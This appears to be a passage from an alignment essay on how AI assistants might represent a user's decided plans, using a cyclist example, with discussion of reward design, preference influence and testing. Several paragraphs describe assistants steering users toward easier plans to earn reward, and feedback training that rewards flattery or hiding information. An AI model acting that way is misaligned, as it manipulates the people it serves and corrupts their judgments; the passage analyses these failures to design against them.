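| Privileged reward | The one the designer considers correct | The designer chooses the wrong one |
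| Unambiguous desirability | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the assistant at least as good as no assistant | It may have to do nothing |

Unambiguous desirability would prevent the assistant from steering her to the easier plan of cycling on Fridays. While she is set on cycling every day, she values completing that plan at 1 and the easier one at 0, so steering would lower her expected value from 0.6 to 0. But the rule also counts attitudes she would have only if the assistant had influenced her. If the assistant could make her hate cycling, the evaluation she would make with that attitude could prevent it from servicing her bike now.

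A designer can't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence using the reward functions alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her example has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob. One obvious candidate for the missing information is whether Diana had decided to exercise and asked the trainer to help her.

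### Plans given as text

An assistant built on a language model usually receives a plan as text. The cyclist might write, "I've decided to cycle to work in October, so only suggest the car if the roads are icy." From this, the assistant can learn what she has decided and when to reopen the question, but not her utilities. The message stays in the model's context, the text it can use when choosing what to write or do next. During training, developers often score or compare whole responses or transcripts instead of rewarding each step.

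The limits on Markov rewards matter less for such a system. A score for a whole transcript can depend on anything in it, so it can reward the walker for returning by the path she took out, if the transcript records that path. It can also give the highest score to many ways of carrying out a partial plan. It still can't express a threshold like the painter's. If the cyclist made her decision in a conversation that is no longer in the context, the assistant receives the same text as it would if she were undecided.

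Scoring whole transcripts also leaves open whose evaluation should count. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on human feedback to the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. The training can therefore reward flattery or hiding information. For example, a cyclist may give a high rating to a conversation in which the assistant talked them into the easier plan.

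Developers train one model on ratings from many people, which creates another difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. If most raters like to hear that driving would be more comfortable, the model may learn to include this in its responses to people who have already decided to cycle.

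To find out whether an agent keeps to a user's plans and reopens them when it should, a tester would have to vary what the user has already decided while keeping her preferences the same.

| What the user says | Forecast of drizzle | Forecast of ice |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm wondering whether to cycle this month" | Mention the car | Mention the car |
| "I've decided to cycle this month" | Help her cycle | Mention the car |

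An agent that always mentions the car gets three of these four cases right, so its overall score would look good even though it never respects a decision. An agent that never mentions the car gets only one case right, the one the first agent gets wrong. The tester would therefore need to report the two cases in the bottom row separately. Putting many unrelated messages between the decision and the forecast would also help, since an agent might respect a plan it has just read and lose track of it later.

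An agent faces a harder choice when the user herself reconsiders her plan. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her original request covers this situation, much as Ulysses told his crew to keep him tied up even if he begged for release. But Alice may have recovered from her health problems, or thought carefully and changed her mind. If she had originally added "unless I still want it tomorrow", the assistant could follow her instruction without deciding whether her earlier or later request should take priority.

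### One utility function or a separate record?

A designer might try to capture all this in a single utility function over histories. It can assign a low value to histories in which the assistant proposes the car on a drizzly October morning and a high value to those in which the assistant warns of ice. As in the painter's case, it can also cover an emergency that nobody listed.

This approach is especially useful when the assistant isn't sure what the woman has decided. Suppose that proposing the car in drizzle has a utility of 1 for her if she is undecided and −2 if she has decided to cycle, because the proposal would annoy her. If there is a 70% chance that she has decided, the expected utility of the proposal is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1, so the assistant should say nothing. It should propose the car only if the chance that she has decided is below one third.

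But the calculation uses the probability that she has decided, so the assistant still needs to represent her decision as distinct from her preferences. The designer can include it in the state or store it separately. A separate record has the advantage that she can read and correct it, whereas she cannot easily check a utility function the assistant has learned from her behaviour.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a detailed structure for such records. The paper is about an artificial agent's own commitments, but the same structure could describe the cyclist's plan.

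| Part of the record | The cyclist's plan |
|---|---|
| Target | Cycle to work every working day |
| Priority | Above comfort, below safety |
| Persistence condition | It is still October |
| Termination condition | She is injured or cancels the plan |
| Permitted behaviour | Warn her of ice, but don't propose the car in drizzle |

In this scheme, a commitment can remain in force even when it requires no action. The cyclist's plan requires nothing of her on a Saturday, but the assistant should still represent it on Monday.

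A record also lets the assistant notice when intentions clash. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), like Roy, counts such clashes as irrational if the person knows of them. Suppose the woman asks the assistant to arrange for her to drive a heavy box to the office on Tuesday morning. If it has recorded her plan, it can point out the clash and ask whether Tuesday is an exception. An assistant with only her preferences would simply choose whichever of the two things she wants has the higher score.

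The main drawback of a record is that it will be incomplete, because people seldom announce all their plans or list everything that would make them reconsider. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a different way to fill such gaps. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A standard for assistants might require them to respect a user's decisions and to speak up when her safety is at stake. The assistant could then warn the cyclist about a flooded road even if she had mentioned only ice.

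Keeping a separate record of her plan does not stop the assistant from steering her. If it earns a reward for completing whatever plan the record contains, it still gains by persuading her to record an easier one. The designer would also have to restrict how the assistant may influence her choice, for example by letting it answer questions about both plans but not argue for either.

An assistant could use both a record of the person's plan and her utility function. On an icy morning, it would find in the record that ice is a reason to reconsider, use her utilities to compare the car with the bus, and tell her which looks better. It would leave the plan in place for the rest of October unless she chose to change it.
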